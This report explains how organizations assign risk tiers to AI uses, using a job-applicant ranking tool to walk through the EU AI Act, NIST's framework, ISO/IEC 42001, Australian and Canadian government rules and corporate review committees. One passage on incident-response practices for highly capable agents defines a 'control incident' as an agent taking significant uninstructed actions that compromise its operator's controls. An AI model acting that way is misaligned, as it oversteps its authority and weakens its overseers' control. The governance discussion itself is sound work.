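# Who Decides Inside an Organization That an AI Use Is High Risk

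## What a risk tier is and what depends on it

A risk tier is a category, such as low, medium or high, that an organization assigns to a use of artificial intelligence (AI) to determine how much testing, review and sign-off that use gets. Organizations use tiers because they cannot examine every use with equal care. Few people would want the same paperwork for a tool that corrects the grammar of internal emails as for one that helps decide who gets a job. The European Union built its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, around the same idea, and the governments of Australia, Canada and the United States have written classification rules for their own agencies.

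A personnel manager's company receives more job applications than her staff can read, so she wants to buy software that reads each one and ranks the candidates. Before she switches it on, someone has to decide which risk tier it belongs to.

Her company is the deployer, meaning an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, whether it built or bought the system. The software firm is the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market. If the company's own engineers had written the ranker, the company would be both. Ranking applicants is the use case, one specific purpose for which an organization uses AI. The manager is the use-case owner, the named person in the business who proposes the use and is accountable for its results. Her proposal enters review through intake, a form and a first check.

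Reviewers then assess the risk twice, before and after counting safeguards. The first assessment gives the inherent risk, for instance that the ranker might push down applicants with gaps in their employment. The second gives the residual risk, which takes into account safeguards such as a test of how the ranker treats men and women, or a recruiter who reads a sample of the rejected applications. Some risk nearly always remains, so a named person has to record the decision to go ahead despite it, and this record is called the risk acceptance.

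An inherent risk rating can already reflect some controls. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), defines inherent risk as the level under existing baseline controls, and residual risk as the level after new ones. By this definition, a company whose recruiters already read every application could start from a lower inherent rating than one whose recruiters read none, even if both bought the same software. Anyone comparing ratings across organizations needs to know which controls each one counted as baseline.

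### Four decisions inside one question

Asking whether the applicant ranker is high risk involves four questions: whether the software is AI, which legal category it falls in, which internal tier the company gives it, and whether the company may go ahead with it.

In Europe, whether a system counts as AI depends on whether it infers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the AI Act's definition, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A program that learned from past hires what a good application looks like meets this definition. A spreadsheet that adds one point for a driving license and two for a diploma probably doesn't, because it only follows rules that a person wrote.

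Real systems are harder to classify. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of an industrial company with more than 100,000 staff classify their own AI projects with a web questionnaire. They often could not tell whether the definition covered their system. The Commission has since published guidance that clearly counts machine learning as AI but, as Schnitzer and colleagues point out, also excludes some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyze patterns, without defining how limited. Mistakes are easy to miss because a ranker that the manager describes as a "filter" may never reach intake.

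A legal category, such as "high-risk" in the AI Act, is a class that a law sets and attaches duties to. In the EU the applicant ranker's category is fairly clear from two law firms' summaries of the Commission's draft guidelines. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates are high-risk. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a tool that generates suitability scores from CVs is high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final choice. The draft is not binding, and the high-risk rules for uses of this kind apply only from December 2, 2027.

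The Commission makes the provider responsible for assessing the legal category, under the supervision of national authorities. The provider assesses the intended purpose, which it sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A deployer that changes the purpose can take on the provider's duties, so it cannot simply rely on that assessment. If the manager skips the specialist product and puts CVs into a writing assistant whose provider clearly and consistently rules out recruitment, her company makes the system high-risk and may take on the provider's duties. If the provider had instead marketed the assistant as good for everything, with no consistent limits, the Commission would already treat it as high-risk.

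An organization sets its own internal risk tier, which can differ from the legal category. In their guide *Risk Tiering AI Use Case* (2026), Kaganovich and Chuvakin, who advise Google Cloud's customers on security, list automated HR screening tools under "moderate risk". They reason that these tools are employee-facing, so a failure stays largely within the organization. They call the categories illustrative, and categorizing is one of the guide's five steps. But their reasoning is a poor fit for a tool that ranks job applicants, who are mostly outsiders. For Australian agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency names recruitment among the areas that need careful attention but does not make it automatically high-risk. A company that operates in the EU can use whatever internal labels it likes, but a "moderate" label does not release it from any duty that the law attaches to high-risk systems.

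A use's risk tier does not settle whether it may go ahead. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies not to treat its assessment tool as authorizing any use. It also explains in its *Standard for accountability* that requiring agencies to report a new high-risk use is not meant to stop them from adopting it. A low-tier use may still be a bad idea if it breaks another law or if a cheaper method without AI would do the job.

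Different people can make each of these decisions. For the ranker, an intake officer might decide that the software is AI, the provider would state the legal category and the company's lawyers would check it, a risk specialist would propose the tier, and an executive would accept the residual risk. Under the Australian procedure, an assessing officer completes the assessment, and a separate approving officer has the authority to approve it and its inherent ratings. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the senior official who runs the program responsible for completing the assessment, unless the department's head names someone else.

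*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organizations outside the EU, recommends that an organization first settle whether it is a provider or a deployer, then assign a preliminary risk category, and then name a business owner and establish who can suspend the use. This order makes sense because a company cannot know whether it is responsible for assessing the legal category until it knows which role it has.

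### What the tier changes in practice

The consequences are clearest in the Australian rules, which attach specific duties to each rating. The table combines the guidance for the assessment tool with the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requirements, for uses within the policy's scope.

| Inherent rating | Full assessment | Who governs the use | Reporting | Repeat review |
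|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not needed, if the approving officer agrees | Use-case owner | Entry in the agency's register | After a material change |
| Medium | Needed, unless the agency narrows the use until it rates low, or drops it | Use-case owner; the agency considers adding a board or senior executive | Entry in the agency's register | After a material change |
| High | As for medium | A designated board or a senior executive | Register, the agency's accountable official and, on deployment, the Digital Transformation Agency | After a material change, and at least every 12 months |

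In a full assessment of the applicant ranker, the manager's team has to define fair treatment of applicants and explain how it will measure it. The team also has to show that the data suit the purpose, report test results or test plans, and cover privacy, oversight and how people can contest an outcome. If every risk is rated low, the team may stop after the opening sections.

Australian agencies attach these duties to the inherent rating. Similarly, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a project's score places it at one of four impact levels, and the level determines the required safeguards. Putting those safeguards in place does not lower the level. Western Australia differs in that it sends a project to its AI Advisory Board if the risk is still mid-range or higher after mitigation, or if the total cost exceeds $5 million.

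Sorting by residual risk saves the board's time for projects whose problems the safeguards have not solved. But it also lets a team avoid board review by promising safeguards, and the board is best placed to check whether those safeguards work. If the manager's recruiters are supposed to catch the ranker's mistakes, someone outside her department should probably check whether they have time to do so. Sorting by inherent risk keeps that check in place, but the board then also reviews some uses that turn out to be well controlled.

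A high tier only creates a duty to answer questions, and people can answer them badly. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three years of the inventories that US federal agencies publish of their AI uses. In the 2025 inventory, agencies had to answer the questions on testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses classed as "high-impact", the federal term for uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. One such use was a résumé-screening tool at the Department of Homeland Security, similar to the manager's ranker. The classification worked as designed and required the department to state the tool's potential impacts, but the department wrote only that these "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment", which didn't tell readers how the tool might affect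 applicants.

### What a wrong tier costs

Suppose the manager's team rates the ranker low on every count, and the approving officer agrees to skip the full assessment, which contains the detailed fairness questions. Nobody then has to ask whether the ranker learned from years of skewed hiring. Yet the Digital Transformation Agency explains how bias arises with almost exactly this case, a screening tool that disadvantages people from certain backgrounds. It warns that underestimating risk at this stage can lead to inadequate risk management, and it tells officers who are uncertain or disagree to choose the higher rating.

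Choosing the higher rating takes up the time of lawyers, testers and executives, and the applications pile up while the manager waits. Gowling WLG (2026), a law firm, tells clients that classification under the AI Act determines their compliance burden, their deployment costs and sometimes whether they can use a system at all. The firm sells advice on such questions, but its point about cost is hard to dispute.

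Overrating risk may also lead people to avoid review. A manager who expects months of forms for a trivial tool may start using it without review. The evidence for this is thin. Kaganovich and Chuvakin describe clients stuck in "analysis paralysis" and urge organizations to look for AI tools that staff use without approval, but they give no figures and do not link the unapproved tools to slow reviews. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), a systematic review of research on employees who bring their own AI tools to work, found that 10 of the 24 studies that examined risks dealt with weakening governance or lost visibility. That count does not measure how many employees avoid review because it is slow, which is unknown.

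The two errors also affect different people. If the tier is too high, the manager has to deal with the consequences within a week. If it is too low, the harm falls on applicants who may never learn that software ranked them, and the manager may not hear about it for years. She therefore has an incentive to prefer the lower tier, and she usually supplies the description it is based on. Even if she is honest, this is a good reason to have someone else confirm the rating.

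### Why organizations tier a use and not a model

A risk tier needs to describe a particular use of a model, because one model can be low risk in some uses and high risk in others. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), by Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM, explains how this came about. Developers used to build a model for each problem, such as whether to approve a loan, so governing the model and governing its use came to the same thing. That is no longer true of foundation models, which are large models that can handle many different tasks. A model that occasionally invents details when it summarizes text may pose little risk to someone who wants the gist of a film review, but the same error rate may pose a high risk to someone summarizing a legal contract.

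It helps to distinguish the model, the system and the use. The model is the trained component, such as a language model. The system is the product around it, including its interface, its instructions and its connections to the company's data. The use is the specific problem that people solve with the system. The manager's recruitment software might contain a language model that thousands of other firms also use, and her staff might use that software both to rank applicants and to draft interview invitations. These two uses of the same model and system deserve different tiers.

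The terms vary between authors, which causes some confusion. Piorkowski and colleagues use "use case" for a whole domain, such as hiring and promotion, and "use" for a specific problem within it, such as analyzing videos of applicant interviews. They also include context, meaning who works with the output and where it goes. The definition accompanying the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* is closer to common practice. Under it, an AI use case is "a specific application of an AI system or systems", and one system can have several use cases that differ in risk.

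The model still matters, because a tendency to invent facts stays with it wherever people deploy it, though the use determines how serious that tendency is. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that an organization can record a model's weaknesses once and reuse the record, so that each new proposal requires fresh thought only about the new use and its context. Their framework is a sketch, which they developed by working through five risks with a panel of five researchers, one of whom was a co-author. They illustrated it with an imagined visitor-center chatbot, so their argument rests more on reasoning than on any trial in a working organization. Schnitzer and colleagues offer some support from practice, as their participants classified a system more confidently when its purpose was clear and often struggled when it had a broad range of functions.

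The Digital Transformation Agency gives agencies two ways to handle a product with many uses, such as Microsoft Copilot, an assistant for general office work. An agency can treat the whole product as one complex use and apply the duties that fit its riskiest application, or it can register each use separately, with its own owner and rating. Both options depend on someone being able to list the uses in advance.

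That assumption is weakest for a general-purpose agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out many kinds of tasks, which people assign after the system is approved. An agent with access to the personnel department's files might summarize a meeting in the morning and rank applicants in the afternoon, and nobody would have filled in a form for the ranking.

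## What NIST, ISO 42001 and the law leave to the organization

An organization that writes its own tiering rules can draw on three main texts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a partner body for electrical standards publish ISO/IEC 42001, and companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet it. The EU AI Act is binding law. None specifies who in the personnel manager's company decides the tier of her applicant ranker, but each limits how the company can decide it.

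### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes outcomes a well-run organization should reach, such as having an inventory of its AI systems. It groups these numbered outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). An organization can pick the outcomes that suit it, because the list, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), is not a checklist or a fixed sequence.

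Seven outcomes in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework bear directly on sorting AI uses into risk tiers. Under Govern 1.3, an organization has a process for deciding how much risk management a use needs, based on the organization's risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk to reach its objectives. Under Map 1.5, it determines and documents that tolerance. Govern 1.6 covers the inventory of AI systems, Govern 2.1 covers written roles and lines of communication, and Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. Under Manage 1.1, the organization decides whether development or deployment should proceed, and under Manage 1.4, it documents the residual risks.

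If the manager's company followed all seven, it would have an inventory entry for the ranker, a written risk tolerance, a document showing who assesses AI risks, and a decision on whether to switch the ranker on. The ranker still wouldn't have a risk tier, because NIST defines none. Govern 1.3 comes closest, but the organization decides how many levels to have, what to call them and what consequences each one has.

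Map 2 calls for "categorization" of the AI system, which NIST explains in Map 2.1 as defining the system's tasks and methods, for example whether it is a classifier, a recommender or a generative model. Despite the name, this does not assign a risk tier. A recommender can suggest songs or job candidates, so a reviewer learns little about risk from the category.

NIST doesn't name a decider either. Manage 1.1 begins "A determination is made" and doesn't specify by whom. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible, but executives can take responsibility for decisions that other people make. So one company could have its chief risk officer rate the ranker, another could let the manager rate her own proposal, and both could reasonably claim to follow the framework. Measure 1.3 does call for independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, to take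 part in regular assessments. This is a weak safeguard for bought software, because the manager didn't develop the system and the wording might not exclude her.

NIST defines risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that learn from personal or other sensitive data, or whose outputs affect people, and lower priority to systems that deal only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data. The ranker clearly belongs near the top. NIST also says that if severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risk.

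Everything between these extremes depends on risk tolerance, which NIST deliberately does not prescribe. Where no law or sector guideline exists, it asks organizations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. This makes sense because a hospital and a game studio should not share one threshold. But a company could choose a very high tolerance, write it down and satisfy Map 1.5. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives, and that organizations can oversimplify or game their measurements.

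When an organization buys the software, the provider and the deployer may measure risk differently. The ranker's provider might report how often the software agrees with experienced recruiters. The manager's company needs to know whether the software rejects qualified people with gaps in their employment, and a high agreement rate would not reveal this if the recruiters also tended to reject them.

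### What NIST has added on generative AI and agents

In July 2024 NIST published a companion profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the profile as a way to identify the risks particular to such systems and choose actions against them. The profile covers risk tiers in slightly more detail than the framework does, and under Govern 1.3 it lists factors to consider when an organization defines or updates its tiers, among them harm to fundamental rights, dependence on other IT systems and unreliable decision-making. It gives the factors no weights, so two organizations could use the same list and reach different tiers.

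NIST is now revising the 2023 framework, and a company that cites outcome numbers in its policy should also record the version.

NIST's 2026 publications on agents mostly concern security and incidents. They use the term "super intelligence", which federal agencies adopted for all AI after an executive order that autumn. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices may also apply to deployers. The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An agent that ranks job applicants because a recruiter asked it to is probably not causing a control incident, so the practices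 can't replace a decision about which tasks the agent may do.

A November draft from NIST (2026) classifies attacks on agents and the defenses against them, and is open for comment until December 18. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. A company that has to assign an agent a risk tier today can take vocabulary and security advice from these publications, but they don't cover who should classify its uses.

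### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organization uses to run its AI work. Its main clauses are mandatory for certification and apply to both providers and deployers.

Clause 5.3 of ISO 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles and to communicate them. The only two it specifies are making sure that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting on its performance to top management. Top management must decide who assigns a risk tier.

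Clause 6.1 of ISO 42001 requires the organization to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Under clause 6.1.2, its risk assessment process must give consistent and comparable results, cover consequences and likelihood, and compare each risk with the criteria. Under clause 6.1.3, it chooses how to treat the risks and writes a statement of applicability, which justifies including or leaving out each control. Designated management must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

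ISO 42001 is stricter than NIST's framework about accepting risk, because a company cannot conform unless someone in management has approved the remaining risk. But the company chooses that person, and it could choose the personnel manager.

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO 42001 adds an assessment of a system's potential impact on individuals, groups and society. This makes it harder for a company to make the common mistake of considering only its own losses. Such a company might rate a system that ranks job applicants by the chance of a lawsuit, though most rejected applicants never sue. The organization must document the impact assessment's result and take it into account in its risk assessment. Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 require it to repeat this work at planned intervals or when significant changes occur.

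Annex A of the standard lists controls from which the organization chooses. Control A.3.2 covers defining and allocating AI roles. Control A.9.4 requires an organization that adopts it to make sure that people use a system for its intended purposes and in line with its documentation. A recruiter would breach that control by ranking applicants with a writing assistant whose provider rules out its use in recruitment.

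A certificate means that an outside auditor examined the management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. Working from samples, auditors check that the company has risk criteria, applies them, records the results and corrects its failures, but they do not redo every rating. The certificate does not cover the ranker as a product.

Suppose the company's criteria put all personnel software in a "moderate" tier, and reviewers follow the criteria and file every form. An auditor could conclude that the process works even though the ranker belongs in a higher tier. A good auditor might object that the criteria neglect the consequences for applicants, which the standard requires the company to consider, so the certificate still has some value. But anyone who relies on a certificate should ask for its scope and the statement of applicability. The ranker's provider may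 hold a certificate that covers its own development work but not how the manager's recruiters use the product.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives more detailed guidance on impact assessments, including their timing, scope, responsibilities, approval and records. It also recommends thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. These come close to a tiering rule, because a use that crosses one gets closer examination, but the organization sets them itself. The document contains only guidance, so auditors cannot certify anyone against it.

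### The EU AI Act's list and its exemption

The AI Act limits an organization's say over whether a system is legally "high-risk". Article 6 sets out two routes to that category, and neither depends on the company's own risk tolerance. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Point 4 of the annex includes analyzing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

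The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that the Act provides for an annual review of Annex III and lets the Commission add uses to the list or remove them when certain conditions are met, so a classification record needs a date. The Commission also warns that a use isn't lawful just because it appears as an example in the guidelines, since other laws still apply.

Article 6(3) contains an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

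- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that converts résumés into a common format could plausibly avoid high-risk status, but the ranker could not. A system that profiles people always stays high-risk, and profiling includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's likely performance at work.

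The provider decides whether the exemption applies, even though it has a commercial interest in selling the system. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the EU's legislators kept it and simplified what providers must enter. No authority approves the exemption in advance, though one can investigate later.

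*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* points out that a customer may be unable to get full information from a vendor because of intellectual property, security or a weak contract. The manager's company should therefore ask for the provider's reasoning before it signs, while it still has bargaining power.

### What a deployer has to do

If the ranker is high-risk, Article 26 gives the company duties of its own. The company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the ranker and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that the ranker is involved in decisions about them.

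Article 26 has no rule about who inside the company confirms the classification. The oversight requirement comes closest to naming a person, but it concerns people who supervise the system once it is running.

Article 27 of the Act requires an assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, but mainly from deployers that are public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, or companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city government that uses AI to rank job applicants would have to do one. The manager's company, an ordinary private employer, would not, although data protection law may require a different kind of assessment. If the company wants a written account of how the ranker could affect applicants, its internal risk tier has to trigger one.

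### When a general assistant ranks applicants

The division of duties changes if the manager drops the specialist product and her recruiters give the résumés to a general writing assistant. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the provider has clearly and consistently ruled out recruitment, a company that uses the system for it has changed the system's purpose and must meet the requirements for providers. These include a risk management system, technical documentation, registration and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems the provider carries out this check itself, so the company would be assessing a model it did not build, trained on data it has never seen. Normally the original provider has to cooperate and supply information,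 but Article 25(2) lifts the duty to hand over documentation if that provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The company would then have all of a provider's duties and little of the material it needs to fulfill them, so the sensible decision is almost always to forbid the use.

If the provider did not consistently limit how the assistant may be used, so that it already counts as high-risk, the company has not changed the assistant's purpose and remains a deployer. That is a better legal position for the company, but a provider that never thought of its assistant as a recruitment tool is unlikely to have written the instructions a recruiter needs.

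Under the draft, terms of service that exclude recruitment would also not be enough to keep an assistant out of the high-risk category if the provider's advertisements show it sorting résumés. Who carries the provider's duties can thus depend on marketing material that the provider may rewrite at any time, so the company should keep dated copies.

It remains unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. A department that adopts the assistant as its standard way to rank applicants has a weak case for saying that the purpose hasn't changed. It is harder to say whether a recruiter who once pastes in three résumés and asks for the best one has changed it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may help. A recruiter can use the assistant this way in a minute, without filling in any form, so a company needs a rule about such uses before they happen.

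### Dates and the state of the guidelines

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the product route. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article numbers and dates are worth checking against an amended text, such as the marked-up version of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

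According to the Commission's draft, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cutoff date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The draft gives the cutoff as August 2, 2026, the original start date, so a company that hopes to rely on this rule should confirm the date in the amended Act.

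The Commission's classification guidelines are late and not binding. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that they were due by February 2, 2026. The draft appeared on May 19 and covers only classification; guidance on the duties will come later. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should write down why.

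### Sector rules in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to Annex III, but some sectors have their own rules. Federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which defines high-impact AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, gave its examiners a framework in November 2026.

In its supervisory framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible and how broad the system's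 permissions are. The framework also mentions accountable executives and use-case owners, so it comes closer than NIST's framework to naming who decides. But it sets no requirements for banks, and examiners can use it only to guide their judgment.

### What each text fixes and leaves open

| Text | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Outcomes to reach: a documented risk tolerance, an inventory, written roles, executive responsibility, a decision to proceed | The tiers, the tolerance and the person who decides |
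| ISO/IEC 42001 (certifiable) | Risk criteria, repeatable assessments, an impact assessment, management approval of residual risk, records of each | The content of the criteria, the tiers and which manager approves |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (guidance) | Recommended steps for an impact assessment | The thresholds and who approves the result |
| EU AI Act (binding; high-risk rules from December 2027) | The list of high-risk uses, the provider's duty to classify and to document an exemption, the deployer's duties, the effect of a changed purpose | Who in the deployer's organization checks the classification, and the tier of every use outside the list |
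| OCC framework (for bank examiners) | Suggested factors for classifying a use | Whether a bank adopts them, and who applies them |

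## Who makes the decision: use-case owners, reviewers, committees and executives

No standard or law names the person inside a deployer who sets the risk tier, so each organization has to appoint someone. Most arrangements follow one of four patterns: the use-case owner classifies her own proposal, a central team classifies it, a team screens proposals and a committee decides the hard ones, or a single executive decides. The manager's applicant ranker could get a different risk tier under each, even with the same written criteria, because an owner, an analyst and an executive know different things about it and have different reasons to want it.

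Companies publish little about how they decide that an AI use is high risk. Seven describe their programs in the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP)'s *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), and Microsoft reports on its own program every year. These are the companies' own accounts, with no outside check of individual ratings. They are good evidence of how a company designed its process but weak evidence of how well it works, since few companies would volunteer a case that their reviewers got wrong.

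### The owner classifies the use

In the simplest arrangement, the manager compares the ranker with the company policy's definitions of low, medium and high risk, picks a rating and writes down her reason. If she picks low, she can switch the ranker on. If she picks high, her form goes to reviewers. The reviewers see only the uses that owners choose to send them.

The case for letting the use-case owner decide is that she knows the use better than anyone. The owner of a hiring tool, for example, knows how many applications arrive in a week, whether her recruiters ever open the low-ranked ones, and which jobs attract people with gaps in their employment. A reviewer would have to ask her for all of it. She also doesn't have to wait for a review, which matters in a company with hundreds of small uses, most of them as harmless as a grammar checker.

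A person who rates the risk of a tool she wants to use has a conflict of interest. If the policy treats anything that influences hiring as high risk, a manager who likes the software will tell herself that her recruiters make the decisions and the software only sorts applications. She may also struggle with the definitions, as the employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study did.

The use-case owner should describe the use because she knows it best. Rating its risk also requires knowing the law, how the company rated similar uses, and how much risk its leaders will tolerate. Someone else, or a fixed rule, should therefore assign the risk tier based on the facts she provides.

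According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, employees working on its generative AI products answer a small set of fact-based questions, and a tool then routes them to the requirements that apply, without asking them to choose a risk level. Staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and Microsoft added quality control to check that the assessments fit the product.

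True answers on the form can still mislead. The manager can truthfully answer that a person makes the final decision, even if her recruiters read only the top 20 of 600 applications. A fixed rule can't catch this, but a reviewer might by rereading a sample of the low-rated forms and phoning the owners. The share of ratings that such a reviewer changes would best measure how serious the conflict of interest is, but Microsoft doesn't give that figure.

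At TELUS, a Canadian communications company, use-case owners get help from specially trained data stewards, appointed by executives in each area of the business. The stewards help their teams submit AI impact assessments and work out which data they can use responsibly. The company's Data & Trust Office runs the program. A separate "Responsible AI Squad" of engineers, policy staff and risk staff meets monthly to review new uses, and any employee can join a group that tests AI tools for weaknesses before release.

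A steward in the personnel department would probably notice that ranking applicants raises questions of fairness, and he could correct the manager's honest mistakes. But the executives of his own part of the business appointed him, so it would be awkward for him to tell them that a tool they want is high risk. The monthly squad is a better check in such cases, if it sees them. IAPP does not report who at TELUS makes the final decision on an assessment.

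### A central team classifies it

When a reviewer decides, the manager submits a description of the ranker to an analyst, for example in the privacy office. The analyst asks for any missing information, compares the ranker with the criteria and with earlier cases, and sets its risk tier. The manager can dispute the tier but can't change it.

The advantage is that the analyst has no stake in the ranker and has seen dozens of other proposals. If the sales department wants software that scores its own staff for promotion, the analyst will notice its resemblance to the ranker and rate the two uses alike, a comparison that two managers rating their own tools would not make.

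IBM's Chief Privacy Office took on responsibility for AI and later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. It extended IBM's system for tracking privacy assessments to cover AI. A core team of project managers and specialists in software, law and compliance runs the process, and compliance specialists in the business units help assess new systems. A separate AI Ethics Board governs policy.

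Those specialists in the business units address the main weakness of a central team, which is its distance from the people using the tool. An analyst who works only from the form is rating the manager's description of the ranker, so the manager's optimism can still affect the rating. Someone who sits near the recruiters can watch how they use the rankings.

The other common problem is a backlog of reviews. Only 10 of the 671 people who answered IAPP's 2024 survey said they would need no additional AI governance staff in the next 12 months, and 64% called their budget insufficient. These figures probably overstate the shortage somewhat, since people who do this work may want more colleagues. In banking, more than a third of institutions in Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), which drew on 230 senior practitioners, named model governance and validation as the main barrier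 to scaling AI. Slow reviews could explain that answer, but so could a shortage of skills or data.

The team's home department also affects what it looks for. In IAPP's survey, AI governance belonged mainly to the privacy function in 22% of organizations, to legal and compliance in 22% and to IT in 17%. Human resources led in none of them. An IT team will tend to ask whether the résumé ranker is secure, and a privacy team whether the company may use the résumés in it. Neither question reveals whether the ranker rejects good applicants, so a central team needs criteria that cover effects on people and a contact who understands hiring.

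IAPP concludes that privacy or ethics and compliance departments are better placed to lead AI governance. It bases this on how confident respondents were of complying with the EU AI Act: 67% were confident where privacy led, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led. These figures measure confidence rather than compliance, and an association of privacy professionals is likely to hear from people who think well of privacy departments. Respondents where IT led may even have had a more realistic view of the work that remains.

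### A team screens and a committee decides the hard cases

An AI governance committee is a standing group from several departments that reviews or approves AI uses. In this arrangement, a small team reads every proposal first, rates the routine ones itself and attaches conditions. Software that ranks job applicants goes to the committee with a short paper, because it affects who gets a job. The committee might ask for a test of how the software treats men and women, and then approve the use, approve it with limits or refuse it.

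Mastercard set up a central AI governance program in 2022. Its core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects from every department under the company's policies, concentrating on projects that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. When the team finds a particular risk, it brings in a specialist, such as an intellectual property lawyer. Potentially high-risk projects go to the AI and Data Council, a group of senior leaders from various functions. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer chair it together.

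The ranker would reach this council because it uses personal information and affects people. According to IAPP, the core team and the council advise departments on concrete steps to reduce the risk. IAPP doesn't mention whether the council can refuse a use, or who decides if a department disagrees. A company that copies the design should specify both in writing.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) built its own risk management tool, which lists all internal and client projects. Before a project starts, the consultants get a first assessment of its risks and the safeguards it will need. If the project goes ahead, specialists assess its business, technical, security, data protection, legal and responsible AI risks. BCG's policy defines high-risk uses to include those that a law classes as high-risk, systems that make consequential decisions, and cases BCG has added itself, such as uses that may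 involve children.

BCG's Responsible AI Council reviews all high-risk uses and gives guidance on them. Some of its senior executives have fixed seats and others rotate. The council and the chief AI ethics officer also oversee the policy and the review process, so if the definition of high risk missed some projects, the council could get it changed.

Randstad is the closest match for the manager's problem, because it recruits workers for other companies. Its legal and data protection department runs AI governance, and a working group handles daily work. An AI steering committee makes the key decisions and pays particular attention to cross-border uses, where laws and ideas of what is acceptable may differ. A Data Ethics Advisory Board considers ethical issues on its own initiative or when the committee asks. Having both a committee and a board would be excessive for most employers. But an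 employer planning to use one ranker in several countries should hear from recruiters in each of them before it assigns a single risk tier.

Microsoft's product teams have to notify its Office of Responsible AI of what the company calls Sensitive Uses, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Reviewers examine these cases. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool that ranks job applicants would clearly qualify, since a job is a life opportunity.

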